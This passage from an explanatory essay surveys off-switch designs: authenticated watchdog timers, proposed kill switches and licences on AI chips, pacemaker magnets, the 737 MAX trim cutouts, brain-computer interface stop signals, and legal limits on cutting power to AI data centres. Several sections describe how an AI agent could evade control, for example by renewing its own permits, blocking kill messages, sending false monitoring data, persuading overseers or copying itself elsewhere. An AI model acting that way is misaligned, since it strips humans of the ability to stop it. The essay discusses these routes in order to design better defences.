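6. If the time runs out, the timer resets the device through a wire to its reset pin.

The untrusted software carries every message, but it can't forge a ticket without the private key, and the nonce prevents it from reusing an old one. If the software discards tickets or doesn't fetch them, the timer resets the device.

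The hub's decision still depends on somebody noticing a problem. The statement in step 3 identifies the device and its firmware, so the hub can use it to detect replaced firmware. The hub can't use it to detect that an agent has misunderstood its task or followed a false instruction in an email, because the firmware hasn't changed. A hub that checked nothing else would keep renewing the agent's tickets while the agent emptied an inbox.

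The hub also has to keep track of how much time it has granted, because each ticket adds to the time remaining. If an agent collected a five-minute ticket every minute, after an hour it would have about four hours of running time left. The hub could prevent this by granting only as much time as had passed since the last ticket, or the timer could have a fixed maximum.

### The checked restart

Xu and colleagues use *gated boot*, in which the start-up code checks after a reset whether the hub currently approves the firmware. If not, the code downloads, installs and starts an approved version. Secure boot alone could refuse to start altered firmware, but the device would then do nothing until somebody repaired it. With gated boot, the hub can also withdraw its approval from firmware that the manufacturer signed correctly but that later proved faulty.

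The start-up code protects itself with *latches*, which are locks that software can close but only a reset can open. It locks the storage that holds its own code before starting the ordinary firmware. The Chromebook's reset circuit uses a flip-flop in a similar way.

Contacting the hub at every start would be slow, so the firmware can fetch approval for the next start in advance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if the hub discovers a fault after issuing this approval, the faulty firmware can survive one more reset. A shorter timer limits how long it can then keep running.

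The system also gives the owner unusually good confirmation of a stop. Once the last ticket has expired, the owner can conclude that the device has reset, even without a message from it. This conclusion depends on the timer working, so the owner should occasionally withhold tickets from a spare device and check that it resets. When the stopped device next contacts the hub, its start-up code sends a signed statement of the firmware it found.

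### Prototypes and costs

Xu and colleagues built the system for three small computers costing about $240, $35 and $15. The timer was a separate board connected to the main one by two data wires and a reset wire. Its chip cost less than $3 in bulk, and they estimated that simpler parts would bring the price below $1. The timer needed 200 lines of its own code and a 3,600-line library to check signatures.

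The main cost was a slower start. The table gives the start-up times in seconds:

| | HummingBoard Edge ($240) | Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 ($35) | Nucleo-L476RG ($15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.98 | 1.25 | 0.01 |
| Approval fetched in advance | 1.25 | 1.73 | 4.35 |
| Approval fetched during start-up | 6.42 | 8.61 | 17.50 |
| New firmware installed | 15.60 | 20.80 | 30.20 |

The cheapest computer took more than four seconds longer even in the ordinary case, largely because it was slow at cryptography. The new firmware in the last test was only 4 kilobytes, so a real update would take longer.

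The timer barely slowed the computers once they were running. With a one-minute timer, test programs ran 0.28% slower on the most expensive computer and 0.64% slower on the cheapest. With a five-minute timer, the slowdown was at most 0.16%. The team also ran each computer for a day with a new ticket every four hours and saw no abnormal behaviour. A day is a short test for equipment that may spend ten years on a lamp post, but the results suggest that the effect on performance is not a serious obstacle.

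Wiring caused some of the difficulty. Resetting the Raspberry Pi's processor did not reset its storage chip, so the storage would have stayed locked after a restart. The team had to solder on a wire to connect the two. Anyone adding such a timer to an existing product should check which components its reset pin resets.

*The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up project, deals with other ways the reset could fail. An intruder could put a device into a low-power state in which the timer stops, or damage its memory by writing to it too often. The project's system, Lazarus, runs the timer as software in a protected area of the main processor and restricts access to the parts that could cause such damage. It needs no extra chip, but the timer shares a processor with the software it controls. For a device that runs an agent, a separate timer with its own power supply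 seems worth a few dollars.

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, has adopted the basic idea by adding an "Authenticated Countdown Timer" to its standard for the TPM, a security chip found in many PCs. The timer restarts the computer when it reaches zero, so a PC maker could offer this kind of off-switch without designing a new chip.

### Two off-switches for AI chips

Some researchers want to build off-switches into the chips that train and run AI models. One proposal requires permission to be renewed, as the authenticated watchdog does, and another uses a kill message.

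In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes chips that need permission to run, because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that may be in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called *security blocks*. Each block would control a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or data routing.

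Each block keeps a count called its *usage allowance*, which is zero when the chip is turned on. The block generates a nonce and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use. If the authoriser approves, it returns a signed licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops working when it reaches zero.

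Petrie's main concern is a well-funded attacker who has the chips, perhaps a secret billion-dollar project that wants to unlock more than 10,000 of them. To use a chip without a licence, the attacker would have to disable most of its security blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Each block would have only about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

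Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block in one chip, including some that use a different type of cryptography and some that use none. A flaw in one kind would then leave the others working. The two breakers at Salem were identical, so they lacked this protection.

The allowance measures work, not time, so an idle chip uses none of it, and a chip running at a tenth of its usual speed takes ten times as long to run out. That suits a regulator who wants to limit the total computing that goes into a model. For an agent that is sending payments, a limit in minutes would be better, because the agent can do a lot of damage with little computing.

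An undergraduate thesis at Princeton, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), describes the kill message. A module on the chip checks data on its way to memory for a 64-byte message from a trusted monitor outside the chip. The module uses a secret key stored on the chip to verify that the message is genuine, and a counter to reject copies of old messages. If the message passes both checks, the module disables or slows the chip's computing. The point where the module reads the data is invisible to both the operating system and the AI model.

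Forzani implemented the module in detailed circuit designs for two graphics processors and confirmed that it accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. The module would take up less than a millionth of the chip's area. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or about 1.4 microseconds on a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second.

The most important difference between the designs is what happens when the message doesn't arrive:

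| Design | Message | If something blocks the message | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated watchdog | Ticket that adds running time | The device resets | Until the granted time runs out |
| Embedded off-switch | Licence that adds operations | The chip stops | Until the allowance runs out |
| Kill message | Order to disable or slow the chip | The chip keeps running | Microseconds after the message arrives |

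A module that acts only on receiving a message can't distinguish a blocked message from one that nobody sent. The secret key protects against false messages but doesn't ensure that real ones arrive. In a later paper, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma and Forzani at Princeton note that both an AI model and a hostile person may try to intercept or block an external trigger.

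The two designs would work well together. An operator could send the kill message first, which would stop the chip almost at once. If the message didn't get through, because it was blocked for example, the chip would still stop later, when its permission ran out.

Neither design is available in commercial AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls Petrie's proposal the most detailed of its kind but describes enforcement built into hardware as "largely theoretical". Petrie expects new chips to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old ones. For now, AI data centre operators need controls outside the chip.

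### A five-minute permit

To see how to choose the length of a permit, suppose an agent runs on a small computer with a timer like the one Xu and colleagues built. A permit expires five minutes after the timer produces its nonce, and each new permit replaces the old one. The computer requests a permit every minute, and each request has a 1% chance of failing.

The computer can make five attempts before a permit expires, if the last one comes just in time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is

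0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. Since a run of failures could begin in any minute of the year, a single computer would stop by accident about once in 19,000 years. An owner with 10,000 such computers would see one false stop about every two years.

The agent can run for up to five minutes after the owner decides to stop it. The delay is longest when the owner has just issued a permit, and falls to about four minutes just before the next renewal.

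These figures depend on when the five minutes begin. If the timer started when the permit arrived, the software could hold on to a new permit until the old one had almost expired. The agent could then run for nearly ten minutes after the owner's decision.

The one-in-ten-billion figure is also far too optimistic, because real failures come in groups. If somebody cuts a cable or the permit server crashes, every request fails until the repair. Suppose the first request still has a 1% chance of failing, but after each failure the next request has a 90% chance of failing too, because the cause is probably still there. The chance of five failures in a row is then

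0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0066

or about one in 150. That is roughly 66 million times the earlier figure, although a typical request is no less reliable than before.

An hour-long outage is certain to cause five failed permit requests, so all 10,000 computers stop within five minutes and stay off until the permit server returns. Requesting a permit every ten seconds would not help, because the extra requests would fail too.

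A longer permit helps during outages, but it delays a deliberate stop by the same amount. A permit long enough to outlast the 26-hour Rogers outage would let a misbehaving agent run for more than a day. A second permit server with a different network provider protects better against outages. To stop the agent, the owner would then have to make sure both servers stopped issuing permits, since either one could keep it running.

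### False stops

For some devices, a false stop does almost no harm. An air-quality sensor that can't reach its owner can't report its readings anyway. But a lift should keep working when its internet connection fails, so Xu and colleagues propose a *safe mode* for such devices. The device starts a second, protected copy of its firmware, which runs the lift but leaves the network off so that an intruder can't get in through it.

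Attackers can also cause false stops on purpose. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (Al Atiiq and Gehrmann, 2024) finds that in both Lazarus and CIDER, the Microsoft system, attackers could easily make devices unavailable by interfering with the tickets. It also finds that an attack on a weakness in the trusted firmware could prevent recovery altogether, so the promise to recover a device unconditionally was too strong.

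Al Atiiq and Gehrmann designed a version of Lazarus that first checks whether the trouble comes from the network or from an attack on the device. It can then run a minimal program that keeps the device usable. Under a network attack, a device using Lazarus was available 1.66% of the time, compared with 99.95% for the new version. The 99.95% includes time spent in the minimal program, which is reasonable for a lift that still carries passengers but overstates availability for a device that has lost its main function.

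Xu and colleagues assume that nobody can block the network indefinitely. They cite the security company Symantec, which found that less than 1% of network attacks of one common type lasted more than 24 hours in the third quarter of 2015. Tickets that last a few days would therefore outlast most such attacks. A few days is reasonable for a sensor but much too long for an agent that can spend money.

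The device's software has the permit's expiry time, so it can save its work or move a machine to a safe position before it stops. This makes a permit less disruptive than cutting power. However, a misbehaving agent gets the same notice and could keep deleting files for its last five minutes.

After a power cut, every allowance on Petrie's chips starts again at zero. If a data centre lost power and its internet connection together, the chips could not work when the power returned until new licences arrived. Petrie recommends licences that last for days and emergency ways to deliver them, such as a satellite link or a storage device carried to the building. The long licences would help during a network failure but not after a restart, so an operator would need one of the emergency routes ready.

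Having thousands of security blocks makes a chip harder to unlock, but it also creates more chances for a fault. As an illustration, if each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that stopped it from working, about 1% of chips would have at least one such block. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects chip makers to control this risk with the methods they already use for other circuits.

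A false stop would also do less harm if an expired permit slowed the chip instead of stopping it. Ma and Forzani simulated an Nvidia A100 and found that restricting parts of its memory system could slow typical language-model work by up to 80%, while most of the other programs they tried slowed much less. Slowing a chip gives an operator who suspects a problem more time to check. But it is weak protection against an agent that already has access to an inbox or a bank account, because even a slow model can issue one destructive command.

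### Stolen keys and control over permits

Permits move much of the risk from the device to whoever holds the signing key. Someone who stole the key to Petrie's system could issue unlimited licences, which would disable the off-switch. In the Microsoft system, the hub also approves firmware, so an attacker who took over the hub could install malicious software on every device. Xu and colleagues assume that the hub is secure and leave its protection to others.

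A kill message carries the opposite risk, that someone who obtained the secret key could turn off chips that were working properly. The key is stored on the chip, so a thief might extract it, and if many chips shared one key, a single extraction would expose them all. Petrie's main design stores only a public key on the chip, and a public key cannot be used to sign licences.

Losing a key can be as bad as having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key in Petrie's design, the chips would use up their allowances and never run again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. These backups also need strong protection, because each one gives a thief another target.

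Petrie also recommends a *quorum*, in which several independent parties must sign a licence together. For example, five organisations might each hold one key, and any three keys would be enough to sign a valid licence. A thief would have to steal three keys, and the chips would keep working if two keys were lost. But any three holders could also stop the chips by refusing to sign.

A stolen key is easier to replace in some systems than in others. The Microsoft system can give devices a new public key in a software update. Petrie would build the key into the circuits to prevent accidental or deliberate changes, so nobody could replace it after a theft. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage.

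Even without a theft, whoever issues permits can stop every device that needs them. A manufacturer could withhold them in a dispute over a bill, or a government from a company it disliked. Petrie suggests that national regulators or the members of an international agreement might authorise AI chips, but leaves it to others to settle who should decide. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, favour building the ability to halt dangerous AI work, and acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI.

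An AI system might also misuse the switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as a research question how to keep a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, from shutting off other AI activities. On a smaller scale, an agent that administers a company's permit server could renew its own permits and let everyone else's expire, so the server should be out of the agent's reach, like the emergency accounts and power strips.

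The owner of a personal agent is the natural person to issue its permits. The owner could keep the signing key on a small separate device and press its button once a day to let the agent continue. Pressing the button would show that a person was still there, although it could easily become a habit. A daily permit would also be too slow for stopping the agent in an emergency. The agent's provider would not need to hold the key, so it couldn't use the permits to pressure the owner. But if the owner lost the device or went into hospital, the agent would stop, so somebody they trust should have a spare.

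## Pacemaker magnets, the Boeing 737 MAX and switching off what a user depends on

A device whose permit runs out stops completely. That may do little harm to the owner of an air-quality sensor, but some people would faint or die if their heart implant did the same. Makers therefore give these implants a stop that turns off only some of their functions. A doctor or nurse triggers it by holding a magnet against the patient's chest.

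A *pacemaker* sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. It normally checks whether the heart has just beaten by itself, and sends a pulse only if it hasn't. During an operation, it may register electrical noise from the surgeon's instruments as heartbeats and withhold pulses that the patient needs.

The magnet prevents this. Every such implant contains a magnetic sensor. In older models this was a *reed switch*, two thin strips of metal that a magnet pulls together. *Impact of magnetic fields from tablets, laptops, smartphones, and household/leisure magnets* (Kamitani, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that implants respond to a field of 10 gauss or more. A pacemaker then typically stops checking for natural heartbeats and sends pulses at a fixed rate. Most makes return to their earlier settings when the magnet is removed.

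The magnet works through a few centimetres of clothing and skin, without a radio link, password or screen. An emergency doctor who has never met the patient can use it. The magnet has to be at the patient's chest, so using it requires physical presence and can't be done over the internet.

Fixed-rate pacing is cruder than normal pacing, and some patients feel unwell because the upper and lower chambers of the heart no longer beat in step. In extremely rare cases, a pulse arrives at a vulnerable moment and sets off a life-threatening rhythm. But most patients tolerate it well, according to the review *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators*.

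An *implantable defibrillator* treats the opposite problem, a dangerously fast rhythm, usually with a shock. Most can also work as pacemakers. A magnet typically suspends the shocks and leaves the pacing unchanged. This helps when a faulty reading makes the implant shock a patient who doesn't need it. But if a dangerous rhythm begins while the magnet is in place, the implant won't treat it, so the staff need an external defibrillator beside the bed.

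Confirming that the magnet has worked is also harder with a defibrillator than with a pacemaker. A heart monitor shows a pacemaker's change to a fixed rate, but a defibrillator's pacing looks the same with or without the magnet. Some defibrillators therefore make a sound. *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* describes newer Abbott models that sound a tone for four seconds when the magnet takes effect and a higher one for six seconds when someone removes it. Treatment resumes only after the second tone ends.

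### Settings that change the magnet's effect

Doctors can program some implants to ignore magnets. The review of phone interference lists such pacemakers and defibrillators from Boston Scientific and Abbott, and pacemakers from Biotronik. Some Boston Scientific defibrillators also have a setting that keeps the shocks off after the magnet is removed. Someone who uses a magnet on an unfamiliar patient may therefore get a temporary stop, a lasting one or none.

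Some implants also don't respond to a magnet right after a clinic's programming device has communicated with them. *When the All-Purpose Tool Fails* reports tests of this in implants from all the major manufacturers. Biotronik's defibrillators didn't respond until five to seven minutes after the session, and Medtronic's pacemakers took a minute and a half. The researchers knew of no earlier report of these delays, even from the manufacturers. A nurse who tried the magnet straight after a check-up could reasonably conclude that it didn't work on that patient.

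Biotronik's defibrillators also turned their treatment back on after eight hours, even with the magnet still in place. That could save a patient if staff forgot to remove the magnet, but it could surprise a team relying on the magnet to prevent shocks.

### A magnet that patients carry

Patients themselves use a magnet with the *vagus nerve stimulator*, a chest implant that treats epilepsy by sending pulses to a nerve in the neck. The implant usually runs for 30 seconds, then pauses for five minutes. *Evolution of the Vagus Nerve Stimulation (VNS) Therapy System Technology* describes a kit with two magnets, one on a wristband and one on a belt clip. A patient who feels a seizure coming can pass the magnet over the implant for an extra burst. *Neural stimulation systems for the control of refractory epilepsy* explains that if the stimulation is causing trouble, the patient can stop it by holding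 the magnet over the implant.

In *Vagus nerve stimulation*, Mohrsen (2020) describes a paramedic's visit to a woman with a vagus nerve stimulator who felt that she was choking. Her breathing and circulation were stable, and she didn't need to go to hospital. Mohrsen notes that overstimulation is often frightening but usually harmless. A patient with a magnet can pause the implant without waiting for a paramedic or a clinic. But the same magnet can start or stop the stimulation, depending on how the patient moves it, and a frightened person could easily make the wrong movement.

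### Accidental triggering by phones

An implant responds to any magnet that is strong enough, not only a doctor's. In an earlier test, an iPhone 6 held directly over the implant caused electrical interference in 14% of 148 patients, but *Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices and Consumer Electronic Devices* reports no sign that it triggered the magnet response. Apple then built a ring of magnets into the iPhone 12 for wireless charging. *Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Magnetic Interference by the iPhone 12* gives the ring's field as about 0.005 tesla (50 gauss), which is five times the level at which implants respond. The paper also cites an earlier report that the phone had interfered with an implantable defibrillator.

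The field weakens quickly with distance. *High-Fidelity 3D Stray Magnetic Field Mapping of Smartphones* recommends keeping an iPhone 13 Pro at least 25 millimetres from an implant. A phone on a table is therefore no danger, but one in a breast pocket may be. Kamitani and colleagues are also concerned about tablets and laptops, because some patients have implants in the abdomen, where people often rest a tablet.

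Surgeons sometimes lay a magnetic sheet on a patient's chest to hold metal instruments. *Interference between surgical magnetic drapes and pacemakers* cites an earlier finding that such a sheet would probably trigger most pacemakers beneath it. It also cites one report of a patient whose heart stopped.

A password would prevent these accidents, but it would also stop the emergency doctor from using the switch. Manufacturers can let anyone use it mainly because an accidental stop usually does little harm. The pacemaker keeps the heart beating, and normal pacing returns when the patient moves the phone away. The defibrillator setting that stays in effect after the magnet is removed is much riskier, because a phone carried in a pocket for a minute could leave the patient without protection for weeks.

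### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had an off-switch that worked as designed but still left them unable to control the aircraft.

An airliner's *horizontal stabiliser*, the small wing at its tail, tilts to keep the nose level without constant effort from the pilots. Pilots call this *trimming*. On a 737, an electric motor turns a long screw that tilts the stabiliser. Pilots run the motor with thumb switches on the control wheel, and the autopilot and other software can run it too. If the motor isn't available, the pilots can turn a large wheel beside their seats, which moves the screw through cables.

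Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make the controls feel heavier as the aircraft approached a stall. Ethiopia's official investigation, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), explains how it worked at the time:

1. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle at which the air met the aircraft.
2. One of two flight computers was in charge of MCAS on any given flight. It used only the vane on its own side.
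3. If that vane showed a steep angle while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, the computer ran the motor to push the nose down.
4. The pilots could interrupt or reverse this with their thumb switches.
5. If the vane still showed a steep angle five seconds after they let go, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

On flight 302, MCAS used the left vane, which failed shortly after take-off and showed 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to warn its pilots when the vanes disagreed, but a software mistake limited the warning to aircraft with an optional display. About 20% of airlines had chosen that display, and Ethiopian Airlines was not among them.

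Boeing had also weakened an older safeguard. On other 737s, pulling back on the control column automatically interrupts any trim that pushes the nose down. MCAS had to be able to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this interruption while MCAS was active. Pulling back, the most natural reaction to a falling nose, therefore no longer stopped the motor.

### What the cutout switches disconnected

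The pilots could also stop MCAS with a pair of *cutout switches* between their seats. Turning off either one cut power to the trim motor. The software could still issue commands, but the motor couldn't carry them out. The switches were an excellent off-switch for MCAS because they didn't depend on the software.

However, the pilots' thumb switches used the same motor. On earlier 737s, one cutout switch was labelled MAIN ELECT and the other AUTOPILOT. Satcom Guru's *stabilizer trim* (2018), a post on a specialist aviation blog, explains that the AUTOPILOT switch blocked only automatic commands, so a pilot could stop the software and still trim with the thumb switches. AviationHunt, a reference site for aircraft engineers, shows that on the MAX the labels became PRI and B/U, for primary and backup. Either switch now disconnected both the software and the thumb switches from the motor.

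A stop that cuts off everything has the advantage that nobody has to diagnose the fault first. Boeing's checklist for the older aircraft already told pilots to use both switches, so a crew who followed it would have lost electric trim there too. But the older switches at least gave pilots the option of keeping electric trim, whereas pilots on the MAX could not stop the software without losing it.

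### Flight 302 and the trim wheel

Zero on the stabiliser's scale means fully nose-down. The flight recorder gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS runs the motor for nine seconds | 2.1 units, down from 4.6 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for about two seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again; the captain reverses it with nine seconds of trim | 2.3 |
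| About 05:40:38 | The crew use the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but the motor doesn't move | 2.3 |
| 05:41:47 | The first officer offers to try the wheel; nine seconds later he says it isn't working | 2.3 |
| By 05:43:11 | The crew turn the motor back on and make two short trim inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts again for about five seconds | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recording ends | – |

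The switches stopped MCAS within 38 seconds of its first action, but the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it. The pilots had to pull on their control columns with an average force of 94 pounds to keep the nose up.

Each unit of movement takes about 15 turns of the wheel, so returning the stabiliser to 4.6 units would have taken roughly 35 turns. The wheel was also too stiff. When pilots pull back on the column, they move the *elevators*, hinged surfaces on the back of the stabiliser. Air pushing on the elevators also puts a load on the stabiliser, and this load grows with speed. The aircraft was flying at 332 knots when the crew used the switches, and it soon passed its limit of 340. Aviation Safety Network says the first officer's attempt failed because of the force the wheel required.

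Slowing down would have made the wheel easier to turn. So would easing the pull on the column, but then the nose would have dropped. The best course was to use the thumb switches to bring the stabiliser nearly back to normal before turning off the motor. Satcom Guru (2019) notes that the official instructions to pilots mentioned this sequence. Following it is a lot to expect of a crew with false warnings sounding, the control column shaking and MCAS activating again every few seconds.

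### The investigators' disagreements

Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS as the only probable cause. The US and French investigators who had taken part agreed that it contributed, but objected that the report included too little about the crew. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, by the French bureau BEA, faults the captain for trying repeatedly to engage the autopilot after the first warning, using too little electric trim and leaving the engines at take-off power. It concludes that the excessive speed and poor trim together made the forces on the column and the wheel unmanageable. It also criticises the airline for sending out information about MCAS electronically without checking that pilots had read and understood it.

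According to the BEA, other crews in simulator sessions found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed. This is useful evidence that the aircraft could have been saved, although the crews in the simulator did not fear for their lives.

The investigators also disagree about why the vane failed. The BEA accepts the vane manufacturer's conclusion that something hit the vane, most likely a bird. Ethiopia's investigators searched the runway area and found neither a bird nor the missing vane. They pointed to the aircraft's earlier electrical faults and complained that the manufacturer hadn't examined the wiring as a possible cause.

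The French criticism of the crew is well supported, but it doesn't excuse the design of the cutout switches. If the wheel works only after the pilots have slowed down and trimmed, it is a poor substitute for the motor in an emergency. In 2018, after an earlier 737 MAX crash, the US regulator, the FAA, ordered revised procedures for pilots. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced that order with one that required new flight control software.

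### Reduced working modes

The magnet and the cutout switch both act outside the software's control, but they leave people in very different positions.

| Stop | What it turns off | What the person still has |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet on a pacemaker | Checking for natural heartbeats | Pacing at a fixed rate |
| Magnet on a defibrillator | Treatment of fast rhythms | Pacing for a slow heart |
| AUTOPILOT switch on earlier 737s | Automatic trim | Electric trim and the wheel |
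| Either cutout switch on the 737 MAX | Automatic and electric trim | The wheel |

The pacemaker's designers chose a simple fixed-rate mode that doesn't use the heartbeat signal, so it still works when that signal is wrong, which is when staff need it. The 737 MAX's trim wheel didn't need electricity or software, but it was hardest to turn after a runaway motor had moved the stabiliser a long way. Designers should therefore test a reduced mode in the state that the fault is likely to leave behind.

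Suppose a blind person relies on an integrated agent to read the screen aloud, answer messages and buy groceries. If the only off-switch stops all three, the person may hesitate to use it, even while the agent is ordering far too much food. A better switch would block the purchases and messages but leave a plain screen reader that can't act by itself. This would have to be separate software that works without the agent, because otherwise a fault in the agent might also stop the screen reader from working.

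### Saying "stop" through a brain-computer interface

The problem is hardest for people who can barely move or speak. A *brain-computer interface* (BCI) measures brain activity and translates it into words or movements. A person who speaks through one may have to use it to ask someone to turn it off.

In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues describe a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Surgeons placed four sets of electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, computers turn the signals from the electrodes into text and can read it out in a synthetic version of his old voice. He can also move a computer's cursor by imagining hand movements. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, wrote almost two million words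 and kept a full-time job.

He can switch cursor control on and off by looking at a button, which an eye tracker detects, but the speech decoder runs all the time. The system starts showing words when it detects that he is trying to speak (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026, *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*). It finishes when he selects "Done" or after six seconds without speech. He then chooses to have the sentence read out or typed into his computer. A *privacy mode* stops the system from saving data but does not turn off the decoder.

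So he has good control over individual sentences, but he can't remove the equipment himself. Care partners connect it each day, which takes about 20 minutes including start-up, and disconnect it afterwards. He rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. An 8% failure rate is too high for an emergency command, although a single word may be easier to decode than a long sentence.

*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, separates control over whether speech comes out from control over its wording. A confirmation step lets the user decide whether speech comes out, which can prevent an unwanted remark, but it takes time and can interrupt a conversation. The delay and interruption are worthwhile for an email or a payment, but a quick way to silence the voice might be enough for a chat with family.

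### Separate stop signals

Some researchers give the stop its own signal. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes a man paralysed in all four limbs who drove a vehicle remotely through an implanted brain-computer interface. He steered and set the speed by moving a cursor. The final version of the system added a separate "click" that braked to a full stop. Using that version, he drove through a simulated town as well as people without paralysis did.

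*Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (2026) describes a robotic frame that moves the arm of a person recovering from a stroke. One decoder detects when the person starts to imagine a movement, and a second detects when they stop. The frame should stop helping when the person no longer intends to move, and with the second decoder they don't have to think of a special command to stop it.

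Both designs make a stop easier for the user to signal, but the signal still comes from the same brain sensors as the other commands, so a loose connector could block them all. The designer then has to decide what the machine does when it receives no signal. A remote-controlled car should probably brake, but a robotic arm holding a cup of hot tea over its user's lap should hold still, because cutting its power might make it drop the cup.

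A more independent signal could come from a muscle. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) suggests a sensor that detects a deliberate twitch and immediately stops the synthetic voice. It would work even when the brain decoder was producing nonsense. To work during a computer crash as well, it would need its own small circuit that cut off the loudspeaker or the motor directly.

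ALS is progressive, however, so a cheek muscle that works this year may not work next year. Eye movements often survive longer, but eye trackers need decent lighting and a clear view of the eyes. The man in Peracha and colleagues' study could choose between his eyes and the neural cursor, so he had a substitute if one worked badly. But both controlled the same interface, so a crash there could disable both. Users therefore need at least two stop signals that fail for different reasons, and someone should retest them as the disease advances.

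### Who else may switch it off

In an emergency, another person may have to act. Peracha and colleagues added a horn button so that the man could attract attention, and later let a care partner operate his interface with an ordinary mouse. A care partner can also disconnect the equipment, which helps if a decoder is producing loud gibberish at night, but they could also do this to silence the man during an argument. The review that proposes the muscle switch emphasises the user's authority over their own communication, and says that features such as start-stop control should protect it.

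The dispute is sharpest over permanent removal. Trial participants often agree beforehand to have the implant removed at the end. Under standard research ethics, this consent is valid unless the participant withdraws it. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, argue that it may lose some of its authority once a person depends on the device and experiences it as part of themselves. They cite Patient R, a woman who lost an implant that predicted her seizures and described it as "a part of me". They want researchers to ask participants for consent again at intervals, and to treat leaving a study as separate from agreeing to removal.

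Zhao and Lin rely on a few cases and philosophical argument, and they don't estimate how many users feel this way. They also accept that the original consent can be valid and that leaving an implant in place carries medical risks. Still, their distinction is sensible, and it will matter to more people because China approved an implanted BCI for ordinary clinical use in March 2026.

The same distinction applies to everyday stops. A care partner should be able to halt a wheelchair or a robotic arm at once, because the user can object afterwards and start it again. Turning off someone's speech also takes away their means of objecting. Unless there is an immediate danger, the care partner should first offer another way to communicate, such as a printed board on which the user picks letters by looking at them.

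The user can also give the stop command through a printed board. The user and the care partner could agree that looking up twice means "disconnect me", and practise it while everything is working. The signal would pass from one person to the other without going through a computer.

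## Cutting power to an AI data centre

A care partner can disconnect a brain-computer interface because the equipment is in the same room. Someone who wants to stop an AI agent in a data centre may not know which building it is in, and probably has no right to enter. Governments have more authority, and people often suggest that a government could cut off the electricity as a last resort.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could legally cut power to an AI data centre quickly. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), the laws for the power grid make no provision for quickly disconnecting an industrial site, least of all on the grounds that its computers are harming people thousands of miles away.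 A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the AI agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

### The escalation ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six levels. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
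| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
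| 5. Force others to disconnect it from the network | Network carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre's operator | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

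The later rungs depend less on the agent's own software, but they depend on more organisations, and slower ones.

Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable agent could itself cause several rungs to fail. It could send its operators false monitoring data, persuade the people who would order a shutdown that nothing was wrong, or break into the systems that would carry out the order. The agent would then be a common cause of failure, like the neglect that disabled both breakers at Salem. If each of the first five rungs failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all five would fail in only one incident in 100,000, but with a common cause they could fail together more often.

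### An agent in a leased data centre

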